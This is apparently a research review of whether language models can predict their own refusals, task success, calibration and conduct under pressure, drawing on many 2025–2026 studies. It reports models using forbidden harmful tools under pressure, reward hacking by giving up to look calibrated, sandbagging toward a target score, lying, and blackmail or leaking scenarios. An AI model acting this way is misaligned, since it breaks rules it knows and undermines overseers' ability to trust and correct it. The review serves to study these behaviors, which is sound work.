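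How often a model predicts it will refuse may be better evidence of self-knowledge than how it ranks prompts by likelihood of refusal. On identical prompts in the biology benchmark, refusal rates ran from 0.6% for models including Llama 3.3 70B to 94.9% for Kimi K2.6. Someone who knew only what assistants usually refuse would be badly wrong about at least one of these models. Sonnet 4.5 predicted its refusal threshold about right, which is some evidence that it knows its own habits. But its threshold may be where most people would guess an assistant's to be, in which case it could have made the same prediction without self-knowledge.

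*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) contains the nearest thing to a cross-prediction control on this kind of question, and its results are mixed. In its benchmark, built from math, coding, social-bias and safety prompts, models predict things like whether an edit to a prompt would change their response. To account for base rates, Zeng et al. subtract the score of a dummy predictor that always gives the model's most common outcome or its average. The 18 models tested showed limited skill beyond this baseline, and several stronger models did worse than smaller ones at predicting changes.

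Zeng and colleagues then trained models to estimate how likely an edit was to change a response, and had them predict each other's behavior. A trained Qwen model predicted Llama's behavior better than Llama did. Qwen and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, each predicted its own behavior better than the other did. These comparisons pool all the domains, so the results might differ for refusals alone.

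I think Gondil's results show that an assistant can rank requests by how likely it is to refuse them, and that the best of the four models could also attach roughly correct confidence to its predictions. Untrained models did less well at predicting their own short answers. The results don't yet show whether factual calibration transfers to self-prediction, because Gondil didn't measure the same models' confidence on facts, and four models would be too few to find a correlation anyway.

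### Stating a rule is harder than judging a case

Models do much worse when they have to describe in general terms what they refuse than when they see the exact request, as Gondil's models did. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models to state their policy for each of 45 categories of harm, with any conditions and exceptions, and compared these policies with the models' replies to thousands of requests. Consistency scores ranged from 0.25 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.80 for o4-mini. DeepSeek-V3.1's stated policy was to always refuse requests for religious proselytizing, but it wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism as the ultimate path to enlightenment when asked for one.

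Llama said it would always refuse requests in 80% of the categories, which fits the other Llama model's tendency to predict too many refusals. But the scores are an imperfect measure of self-knowledge, because Mittal treated every type of rule as predicting refusal on all 9,450 harmful requests, which make up most of the test. A model's consistency on those requests is the share it refused, so o4-mini could have come first just by refusing more. o4-mini also declined to describe its policy for 13 categories, which Mittal left out of the score. Many of the other mismatches came from requests rewritten in dialect, in another language or with misspellings. GPT-4.1 refused 67% of the original requests and 23% of the rewritten ones, a drop that a rule about categories couldn't describe.

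### Newer models

No published study appears to have repeated Gondil's design on later models. The closest evidence comes from Jordan, who needed questions that Claude Opus 5 would sometimes refuse, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about its problems. A question was usable if Opus 5 refused it at least once in four attempts. The table compares three ways of writing such questions.

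| Who wrote the questions | What the writer had to go on | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Its own sense of what it would find hard | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Examples that Opus 5 had refused and answered | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | A written description of the kind of question | 10 of 100 (10%) |

Jordan concludes that models predict their own refusals poorly. The comparison with the second row is a little unfair, since GPT-5.6 Sol had a record of Opus 5's behavior that Opus 5 lacked. Without that record, GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than Opus 5. Inventing a borderline question is also harder than judging one, so Opus 5 might still do well on Gondil's test. A few dozen examples of a model's past refusals may therefore be more useful for predicting its refusals than asking the model.

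Safety classifiers complicate repeating the experiment on current Claude models, and Gondil's design doesn't address them. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the classifiers on recent models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, can decline a request before the model produces any output or cut the output off partway. Across 7,664 test prompts, Jordan counted 794 such blocks for Opus 5 and 790 refusals that the model wrote itself.

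The classifier is a separate system, so knowledge of its own habits gives the model no insight into what the classifier will stop. If *b* is the share of requests that the classifier blocks and *r* is the share of the rest that the model refuses, users see a refusal rate of

$$b + (1 - b)\,r.$$

On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, the classifier blocked 17.4% of prompts and Opus 5 refused another 6.2%. The model therefore refused about 7.5% of the prompts that got past the classifier, while users would have seen 23.6% of all prompts refused. If Opus 5 predicted a 7.5% refusal rate, it would be right about its own behavior but 16 points below the rate users would see. According to Anthropic's *fable 5 fallback billing guide*, both kinds of refusal return the same status to developers, and a separate field identifies the classifier. Researchers who don't check that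 field would count the classifier's blocks as errors in the model's predictions about itself.

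## Can an agent predict whether it will succeed?

An agent is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Whether it fixes a software bug depends on the bug as well as the model, whereas whether a model refuses a request depends almost entirely on the model. To predict its success, an agent has to judge how hard the task is, what approach it would take and whether the result would work.

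### Predictions before starting

Barkan and colleagues ran three experiments on whether models can predict their own success. In the first, models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks. The researchers told each model not to solve the task yet, and warned it that failing a task it had said it could solve would be a very serious mistake. In a separate conversation, the model attempted the task, and automatic tests checked its code.

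The researchers turned off hidden reasoning, because a reasoning model could have solved the whole problem before giving its estimate. The results therefore apply to quick judgments, and a model with time to think might do better.

Every model overestimated its success rate despite the warning. Most ranked the tasks better than chance, but newer and larger models generally ranked them no better than older and smaller ones. Among Claude models, however, the more capable ones were less overconfident and seemed to rank tasks better. Even so, most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several GPT and Llama models.

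These AUROC scores are similar to those from an earlier study by Cash and colleagues, in which models and people predicted their results on trivia and on interpreting hand-drawn illustrations. The models were generally as good as people, or better, at ranking questions by how likely they were to answer them correctly. Predicting success on a short coding task may therefore be about as hard for a model as predicting whether it knows a fact. This comparison is rough, because the two studies used different models and tasks.

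### Nine contracts

In the second experiment, each model played a software contractor who received nine job offers in a row. It earned $1 for a correct solution and lost $1 for a wrong one. For each offer, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned whether the code had passed. Earlier offers and results stayed in the conversation, and the prompt included an instruction to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

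Half the jobs came from 271 tasks that every model had solved in the first experiment, and half from 193 tasks that every model had failed. If a model accepts a share *a*<sub>1</sub> of the solvable jobs and a share *a*<sub>0</sub> of the unsolvable ones, its expected profit per job is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a_1 - a_0).$$

Accepting every job earns nothing on average, and so does declining every job. A perfect contractor would earn 50 cents per job, or $4.50 per sequence. How much a model earns depends on how well it ranks the jobs and where it sets its cutoff. Suppose it estimates a 95% chance of success on every solvable job and 85% on every unsolvable one. If it accepts every job above 50%, it earns nothing on average, but if it raises the cutoff to 90%, it earns the maximum with the same estimates.

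Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved in roughly this way. By the fifth offer it accepted about half the jobs, which is the ideal rate, and its profits rose. Its AUROC did not improve, and its stated chances of success fell only a little. GPT-4.1 barely changed its acceptance rate and roughly broke even. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnets. At the end, every model still predicted success on more than half the jobs.

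Even a perfect score in this game wouldn't show that a model has self-knowledge. The game used only tasks that all the models had solved or all had failed, so a model could score perfectly by judging which tasks are generally easy. It left out the other 676 tasks, on which the models' results differed and self-knowledge would have mattered most.

Barkan and colleagues then checked whether the models' decisions made sense given their own estimates. For each level of accumulated profit *w*, they looked for a cutoff *p* such that the model accepted jobs above it and declined jobs below it. These cutoffs correctly predicted most of the decisions. At the cutoff, a rational contractor is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

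$$p\,u(w+1) + (1-p)\,u(w-1) = u(w),$$

where *u*(*w*) is how much the contractor values having a profit of *w*. Suppose the cutoff is 70% when the profit is zero. If we set *u*(0) = 0 and *u*(1) = 1, then *u*(−1) is −0.7/0.3, or about −2.3. Losing a dollar then counts 2.3 times as much as gaining one.

All the models were risk-averse in this sense, and their choices were approximately rational given their estimates. They earned less than they could have because the estimates were too high. Risk aversion partly offset this by leading them to decline some jobs they would otherwise have accepted out of overconfidence.

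The researchers take the match between the model's estimates and decisions as evidence that its stated confidence reflects whatever guides its choices. However, the model wrote its estimate just before its decision, on the same line, so it may have chosen the decision to fit the number. Asking for the decision in a separate conversation would be a stronger test.

Overconfidence would also make it harder for a model to hide its abilities by aiming for a particular test score. Suppose a model can solve 40 of 100 problems, estimates that it can solve 80, and aims to score 50. It would deliberately fail 30 of the 80. If it picked those 30 at random, it would score about 25, half its target. Barkan and colleagues expect such errors to be large enough for evaluators to notice.

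### Confidence during the work

An agent learns about a task by working on it, so its predictions should improve as it works. The third experiment tested this on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix reported problems in real software. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls, and after each one it estimated its chance of success. It was told that it was being evaluated on the accuracy of these estimates, not on whether it completed the task. The experiment covered five OpenAI models and five Claude models, counting the same model with and without reasoning as two.

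Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident as it worked. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. At first they also got better at telling tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail, but later they became worse at this than when they started. Their confidence had risen quickly on tasks they went on to complete and slowly on tasks they went on to fail. For example, a model's confidence might reach 90% on the tasks it would complete while it was still at 70% on the tasks it would fail, and later reach 90% on those too.

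Most of the OpenAI models ranked the tasks somewhat better as they went along. But only four of the ten models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning) did significantly better after submitting their work than after the first tool call. Several Sonnet models ranked tasks much better when the researchers asked them to reflect on a solution they had submitted. Reasoning models did no better than the others. This surprised the researchers, who had expected reasoning training to encourage agents to notice and correct their mistakes.

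### A fresh copy as the judge

In that experiment, agents assessed their own work in the same conversation. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues instead had a fresh copy of the same model make the assessment. Their method extends P(IK), a model's estimate of whether it knows an answer, to whole tasks.

The study used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that requires changing 107 lines of code on average. Before the work began, the judge saw the task and could read the existing code. During the work, it saw what the agent had done so far. Afterward, it saw the finished patch, the set of changes the agent proposed. It could never run the code or the tests. In one version, the judge was prompted to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

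| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

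All three models grew less confident during the work and became confident again once they saw a finished patch. The drop in confidence gave almost no information about whether the agent would succeed, because it was about as large on tasks that the agent completed as on tasks that it failed. With Opus 4.5, confidence fell by 46 points on the successes and 38 points on the failures. An overseer who stopped runs when confidence dropped would have stopped many that were going to succeed.

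Opus 4.5's calibration also seemed to improve halfway through, when its ECE fell from 0.31 to 0.19. Its estimates were falling for successes and failures alike and happened to be close to the true success rate at that point. Over the same period, its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52, barely better than guessing. Gemini 3 Pro's AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but its estimates stayed far too high.

The Claude Sonnets in the earlier experiment grew more confident as they worked, whereas Opus 4.5 grew less confident. The experiments used different models and tasks, but they also gave the models different roles. The Sonnets reported on their own progress, while the copy of Opus 4.5 reviewed someone's unfinished work and was told to consider signs of confusion. A change in confidence may therefore depend as much on how researchers ask as on how the task is going.

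Seeing the finished patch also seems to have made the judges overconfident. On a task to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the judge gave a 45% chance of success before the work began, noting that the agent would need the exact name of a setting in the underlying software. After seeing a sensible-looking patch, the judge gave 82%, but the patch failed.

For all three models, estimates made before the work had a slightly higher AUROC than estimates made after it.

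| AUROC | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| After the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| After the work, looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 is 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and 0.42 to 0.67 after it. An agent that guessed at random on 27 successes and 73 failures would usually score between about 0.37 and 0.63. The models were overconfident, but these data are not enough to tell whether they could rank the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance.

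Always answering 50% would have earned a Brier score of 0.25, and none of the three models beat that in any condition in the table above. Opus 4.5 came closest, with 0.26 when it looked for bugs. It would have scored 0.20 by always answering 27%, its actual success rate.

GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini overestimated each other's patches as well as their own, so favoritism doesn't explain the high estimates. On a subset of 25 tasks, GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. All three models also made similar mistakes, apparently because they judged most tasks to be easy. Before the work began, they agreed for 87% of the tasks on whether the agent would succeed, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

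These models can be overconfident about facts as well as about their own success. Opus 4.5's estimates of its success after the work were 34 points too high. Claude Opus 4.6, a slightly later model, was also far too confident on the hard questions of *Humanity's Last Exam*, most of which it got wrong.

### Looking for bugs or rescaling the numbers

Telling the judge to look for bugs gave the lowest expected calibration error of the three conditions for every model. Compared with an ordinary review, the error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Opus 4.5. The cost per task rose from $0.23 to $0.52.

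Looking for bugs can expose a specific flaw that an ordinary review misses. In one task, the agent had to make a library catalog return a new identifier, and its one-line patch failed. An ordinary review had given the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting judge gave it 25%, because it followed the code further and found that a later step would still drop the identifier.

But requiring a judge to list problems might just lower its estimates equally for good and bad patches. Kaddour and colleagues checked this by measuring how far the estimates fell in each group.

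| Average fall in the estimate | Patches that worked | Patches that failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

For GPT-5.2-Codex, looking for bugs lowered all the estimates by about the same amount. Someone could get that effect more cheaply by correcting the original numbers. The researchers did so with Platt scaling, which replaces each estimate *s* with

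$$p' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as + b)}}$$

and chooses *a* and *b* to fit a record of past outcomes. This reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug hunt. Rescaling did better because it could move the average all the way down to the true success rate, whereas the bug hunt moved it only about a third of the way.

Platt scaling can't improve AUROC when *a* is positive, because it leaves the order of the estimates unchanged. When the original estimates barely separate successes from failures, the fitted curve is nearly flat and gives almost every task about 35%. The ECE of 0.01 is suspiciously low, because chance alone makes the success rate in a sample of 100 tasks vary by about five points. The researchers probably fitted and tested the correction on the same tasks. On new tasks, the ECE would likely be higher, though still well below 0.30 if the success rate stayed similar.

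For Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5, the estimates fell more for patches that failed than for patches that passed, so looking for bugs may have given the judge information that rescaling can't add. These differences weren't statistically significant either (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09). If they are real, a developer with a record of past outcomes could have the judge look for bugs and then rescale its estimates.

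### How tools affect confidence

Using a tool can make an agent misjudge its chances of success, and some tools do this more than others. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared a search tool with a tool for running Python code. It tested Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, without a tool, with a prompt telling it to use the tool, and after reinforcement learning that taught it to use the tool. The table shows the model's average confidence on questions it got wrong in all three cases.

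| Questions | Tool | Without the tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (general knowledge) | Search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA (facts from several sources) | Search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | Python | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| AIME 2025 (competition math) | Python | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| MATH-500 (competition math) | Python | 97% | 91% | 89% |

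The model became more confident in its wrong answers when it used search and less confident when it used Python. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each tool gives. Broken code produces an error message, but a search nearly always returns something, and a page that shares words with the question can look like support for a wrong answer.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the subject, since the model had search only for factual questions and Python only for math problems. The model also used Python badly at first. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 63% to 49% when it was prompted to use the tool, so it may have been less confident because its attempts were going wrong. Those failures can't fully explain the lower confidence, because accuracy rose to 77% after training and confidence in wrong answers still fell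 a little further, to nearly 90%.

The researchers also trained search agents to state better confidence. One of the rewards they tried is the reward that Wu and colleagues used in mathematics, *y* − (*q* − *y*)², where *q* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They compared it with a reward for correct answers alone, and with a new reward that pays

$$1 + \beta_1\bigl(1 - (1-q)^2\bigr) \;\text{ if correct}, \qquad -\beta_2 q^2 \;\text{ if wrong.}$$

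The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA that the agents had not trained on.

| Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 34.8% | 0.610 | 0.702 |
| *y* − (*q* − *y*)² | 21.2% | 0.027 | 0.983 |
| New reward | 36.6% | 0.192 | 0.763 |

The middle row shows good calibration but low accuracy. Under this formula, a model that has a chance *p* of being right and states *p* as its confidence earns an average reward of *p*². With a 10% chance, that is 0.01. A useless answer given with 0% confidence earns 0, so the model gains almost nothing by trying on hard questions. Xuan and colleagues interpret the result as the model exploiting the reward. Unlike a weather forecaster, any model that predicts its own success can make its prediction come true, so it can be calibrated by giving up and saying it will fail.

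The new reward prevents it by giving at least 1 for any correct answer and at most 0 for any wrong one. If β<sub>1</sub> and β<sub>2</sub> are equal, the model still gets the highest expected reward by stating its true chance of being right. Calibration improved less, but accuracy did not fall, and the two larger models the researchers trained showed the same pattern. The researchers report that the improvement from training on a fixed copy of Wikipedia also carried over to live web search. However, these agents stated their confidence after answering, which is easier than predicting success at the start of a long task.

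### Training agents on their own outcomes

Hathidara trained agents to predict the outcome of a whole task while still working on it. At every step, the agent chose an action and stated its confidence *c* that the attempt would succeed. After the attempt ended, the agent received a reward of 1 − (*c* − *Y*)² for each stated confidence, where *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, and compared several versions of the reward.

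| ALFWorld | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, all steps | 0.419 | 0.053 to 0.115 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.250 | 0.044 to 0.054 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.737 to 0.790 |
| Success rate for the most confident tenth of early steps | 49% | 56% to 66% |

Most of the fall in ECE came from learning the base rate. The agent completed about 20% of its attempts, but successful attempts were much shorter than failed ones, so only 5.7% of steps came from successful attempts. The agent's average confidence fell from 47.5% before training to between 8% and 16% afterward. Always predicting 5.7% would have given an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.054, which is as good as the worst trained agent's score and not much worse than the best's.

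The rise in AUROC is better evidence that the agent had learned something. A control agent trained only to write its confidence in the right format showed no clear improvement. Hathidara looked at the first three steps because, over a whole attempt, the number of steps alone helps predict the outcome. An agent that hasn't finished after 40 steps has probably failed, and noticing this takes no insight into the attempt itself.

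Even the untrained agent's predictions carried some information once it had seen the result of an action or two. At the first step, its most likely response was 50% on each of 64 tasks. Training made first-step predictions more informative, raising their AUROC from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. It did not measurably help the agent recognize which of several attempts at the same task would succeed. In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, training did improve this early in an attempt, but the improvement faded as the attempt went on.

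These gains wouldn't have helped an overseer who let the agent attempt only the half of the tasks it was most confident about. The success rate on those tasks would have been 36% before training and 35% to 36% after. The agents trained separately in each environment, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent that has learned to predict its success at household chores could predict its success at adventure games. One reason to doubt it is that Yax and colleagues found that, on factual questions, trained confidence followed accuracy closely only near the training data.

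### Can newer models underestimate themselves?

By contrast, *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) found that recent models underestimate their own capabilities. The models estimated their scores on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, gave itself about the same score as Haiku 5.5, from Anthropic's line of smaller models.

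The models could also name their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their size or version, which they can read from their instructions in ordinary chat products. Access to the web and coding tools, which they could have used to test their own abilities, barely changed their estimates. The small changes came mostly from models working out when their training data ended and inferring that they were released after that. Variengien suggests that models' self-assessments come largely from text about earlier models and much less from solving hard tasks in training. This explanation is a hypothesis, and Variengien describes the experiments as quick.

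*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Nie, 2026) found that models can underestimate their knowledge of economic data, stock prices and interest-rate decisions. GPT-5 answered 76% of the questions correctly but claimed to know only 38% of the answers. When it said it didn't know, it was still right 61% of the time, compared with about 27% for guessing. These figures imply that it was right almost every time it did claim to know. But models could also claim to know about events up to seven quarters after their actual knowledge ended.

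Some of the disagreement comes from the questions. "I don't know" is not a probability, and a cautious model might say it whenever it is less than certain. A score on a capability index isn't a probability either. To turn it into one, a model would also have to know how hard the task is. A simple formula from educational testing shows how this can go wrong. If θ is the ability of the test taker and *d* is the difficulty of the task,

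$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - d)}}.$$

Suppose an agent's ability is 2 and a task's difficulty is 3, so its true chance of success is 27%. If the agent estimates its ability as 1 and the difficulty as 0, it will predict 73%. It is badly overconfident even though it underestimated its ability, because it underestimated the task's difficulty by more.

This kind of mistake is easy to make on software tasks. A bug report describes what is wrong but may not mention the other files that need changing or the cases the tests will check. A model can also score high on general benchmarks and still fail at a particular job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead the index, met the standard for an employee. A model could therefore underestimate its position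 on the index and still be overconfident about its ability to do this work.

The age of the models may matter too. The coding experiments used models that were available by early 2026, while Variengien tested models from the end of that year. If a model's estimate of its ability comes from text about its predecessors, the estimate will fall further behind its actual ability as models improve faster. An agent that always predicts 75% goes from overconfident to underconfident as its success rate rises from 30% to 90%. In Barkan and colleagues' first experiment, newer Claude models were less overconfident, which would fit such a shift, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

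Newer models still overestimate themselves on hard problems. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra greatly overestimated its chances on the open conjectures in Khaitan and colleagues' test. So a task's difficulty probably affects overestimation more than the model's release date does.

A researcher could separate these explanations by asking one current model for its position on the index and its chance of success on tasks ranging from trivial to nearly impossible. The model would also predict an older model's success on the same tasks, and the researcher could check those predictions against the older model's record. If it overestimated the older model too, it would be misjudging the tasks. If it judged the older model correctly and gave itself the same chances, it would be assuming that its own abilities match the older model's.

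## Can a model predict how it would act under pressure or with tools?

An agent may follow a rule at the start of a job and break it later, after its tools have failed several times and a manager has demanded results. To predict this, a model needs to know both the rule and how it responds to pressure. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models jobs in simulated workplaces. Each agent had two tools that could supposedly finish the job, a safe one and a harmful one that its instructions warned against using. The safe tool always returned an error, and the pressure grew over as many as 12 messages, for example through tighter deadlines and more senior senders.

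When asked whether they were allowed to use the harmful tool, the models answered no in more than 99% of cases, yet they used it in 10.5% (OpenAI's o3) to 79.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) of scenarios. Their behavior without pressure was also a poor guide to their behavior under pressure. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash both used the harmful tool in about 4% of scenarios without pressure, but under pressure Sonnet 4 used it in 12% and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 78%.

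A model could correctly answer "Are you allowed to?" while expecting to break the rule, because the question is only about the rule. In a study published in September 2026, Blandfort and Pawar asked nine models from six labs to predict what they would do on this benchmark and eight other tests. Three of the models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) were tested both with and without reasoning, so the researchers count 12 models.

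### How the test works

The sycophancy test measures how often a model gives in when a user disagrees with it. Each condition is a school or university subject from MMLU, such as high school chemistry. The model answers 20 questions on the subject, and after each answer the user insists that a different option is correct. If the model gets 16 chemistry questions right and then abandons four of those answers, its rate for chemistry is 25%.

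In a separate conversation, the researchers describe the situation and ask the model to predict in how many of 100 such cases it would change its answer. The measured rate for chemistry is 25%, so a prediction of zero would be 25 points too low. They repeat this for 23 subjects and calculate the correlation between the predicted and measured rates.

Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject, so its predictions didn't rank the subjects. It also predicted 0% for "a capable AI assistant". When it saw the exact questions and the user's objections, its predictions had a correlation of +0.20 with its behavior. The average of the other models' measured rates correlated more strongly with Llama's behavior, at +0.37.

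A model's sycophancy rate also depends on how the user objects. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) ran about 760,000 controlled trials on 11 leading models. Some objections asserted the opposite answer, while others only challenged the model's answer, and the models' rankings under the two kinds were almost unrelated. A model told only that the user disagrees therefore lacks some of the information it needs to predict its own behavior.

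The other tests follow the same pattern. In the reward hacking test, the model takes an exam that awards the most points for an option it believes is wrong. In two tests, it works as an airline's customer service agent, and customers keep demanding changes that the airline's policy forbids. The researchers count how often it makes a forbidden change and how often it hands the customer over to a human. In the lying test, the researchers pressure the model to assert the opposite of statements it believes when asked neutrally. The last test uses Anthropic's scenarios about blackmail, leaking documents and letting someone die.

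The table shows the average correlation between the predictions and the model's measured behavior on each test. In the last column, the prediction is the average measured behavior of the other models.

| Behavior | Model predicts itself from a description | Model predicts itself from the exact items | Model predicts "capable AI agents in general" from the exact items | Other models' behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
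| Demographic bias in decisions | −0.11 | +0.26 | +0.26 | +0.31 |
| Using a forbidden tool (*PropensityBench*) | 0.00 | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.46 |
| Answering questions correctly | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.40 | +0.83 |
| Giving in to a user | +0.03 | +0.37 | +0.43 | +0.67 |
| Reward hacking | +0.02 | +0.29 | +0.38 | +0.89 |
| Breaking the airline's policy | +0.01 | +0.11 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Handing the customer to a human | +0.08 | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.38 |
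| Lying under pressure | +0.08 | +0.20 | +0.37 | +0.73 |
| Blackmail, leaking and lethal inaction | +0.19 | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.30 |
| Average | +0.04 | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.53 |

Blandfort and Pawar chose their prompt wording using separate conditions and wrote down 13 expected results before the final scoring. Nine came out as expected and one partly did. The averages are more reliable than the individual rows because some tests had as few as seven conditions, which gives a single model's correlation a standard error of about 0.4.

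### More information helps a little

When models were given a description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of only +0.04 with their measured rates. The correlation rose to +0.19 when the researchers showed each model its own rates in other conditions and asked it to predict the remaining ones, and to +0.24 when they showed it the exact items. That is still low, even allowing for noise in the measured rates, and was typically about 27% of the correlation a perfect predictor could have reached.

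The improvement came from the items themselves. When the researchers described the measurement procedure in detail without showing any items, predictions did not improve.

Models predict their own behavior somewhat better when they compare situations than when they estimate percentages. When models had to choose which of two described situations was more likely to lead them to act in a certain way, their choices gave a correlation of +0.22, almost as high as when they saw the exact items. Choosing between two situations doesn't require a model to state a rate for its own misbehavior, and it may be easier than estimating a percentage.

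Embarrassment doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, though, because another way of avoiding an admission didn't help. The researchers tried a survey technique in which the model sees a list of behaviors and says only how many of them it would engage in. Half the lists include the sensitive behavior and half leave it out, so the difference between the average counts gives its rate without the model admitting to it in any single answer. On the four tests that used this technique, the correlation was zero.

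### Whose behavior do the predictions describe?

A correlation of +0.24 might reflect weak self-knowledge, or it might reflect general knowledge of AI assistants, for example that they give in more often on obscure questions. The generic-agent question, asked about the same items, separates these explanations. Answers to it correlated with the model's own behavior at +0.28. The difference of about 0.03 in favor of the generic question isn't statistically significant, and the 95% interval allows an advantage of at most 0.03 for asking about the model itself.

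The generic question did much better on *PropensityBench*, with a correlation of +0.43 against +0.06 for the self-question. The models could predict which scenarios would lead an agent to use the forbidden tool, but mostly failed to apply this to themselves. The self-question seemed to do better on the airline tests, but those tests had only seven conditions.

The average of other models' predictions about themselves had a correlation of +0.35 with the target model's behavior, compared with +0.24 for the target model's own predictions. This comparison somewhat favors the other models, because averaging several predictions removes some of their random error. A fairer test compares each model's predictions separately with every model's behavior. On average, a model's predictions had a correlation of +0.27 with its own behavior and +0.25 with another model's, a difference of only 0.02.

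The models also had no special advantage when predicting from their own records. Claude Sonnet 4, which was not one of the 12 models, read each model's record and scored +0.28 when predicting its remaining rates, compared with +0.19 for the models themselves. Sonnet 4 might just be a better forecaster, so the researchers also had six models read one another's records. These models scored +0.24 when predicting their own behavior from their own records and +0.25 when predicting other models' behavior from those models' records.

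Another test used the differences between a model's predictions for itself and for a typical agent. For example, a model might predict that it would give in more often than a typical agent on law questions but less often on chemistry questions. If these differences reflect self-knowledge, the model's actual behavior should differ from the other models' average in the same directions. Across four versions of this test, the correlations ranged from −0.03 to +0.05, and none was distinguishable from zero.

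These results suggest that models answer questions about themselves largely from a general idea of how AI assistants behave. They could get this idea from text about earlier assistants, but a model's pretraining data can't include its own behavior, as *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides some contrary evidence. Models explained their answers, and other models used the explanations to predict the first models' behavior. A model's own explanation improved these predictions more than one written by a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This may show that models have some private knowledge of how they reached a particular answer, but it doesn't show that they know how often they would lie or break rules across many situations.

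### Predicting accuracy and predicting conduct

The question-answering test makes it possible to compare how well the same models predict their factual accuracy and their conduct. When given the exact items, models scored +0.43 at predicting their accuracy by subject, the best result of the nine tests. The other eight averaged about +0.21. This gap could be read as showing that models know more about their own knowledge than about their behavior.

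But the models' predictions of their own accuracy reflected little that was specific to themselves, since they matched other models' accuracy almost as well, at +0.40. The models mostly do poorly on the same subjects, much as Moran and Whiting found for individual questions.

Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much there is for self-knowledge to explain on each test. Let *r*<sub>pool</sub> be the correlation between a model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and let *c* be the highest correlation that noise in the measurements allows. The model-specific share of the reliable variation is then

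$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2.$$

For example, if the other models' average correlates at 0.6 with the model's rates and the ceiling is 0.8, the share is 1 − (0.6/0.8)², or about 44%. The share was about 4% for accuracy by subject, 62% for using a forbidden tool on *PropensityBench*, and about 97% for breaking the airline's policy.

With a share of 4%, even perfect self-knowledge would add almost nothing to a general sense of which subjects are hard, so the failure to find it there means little. On the airline's policy, models broke the rules in different situations, and the other models' behavior did not help predict a given model's. A model needed to know its own tendencies, but its predictions reached only +0.11. This is stronger evidence that self-knowledge is missing, although the 97% is an upper limit that depends on which models are in the study.

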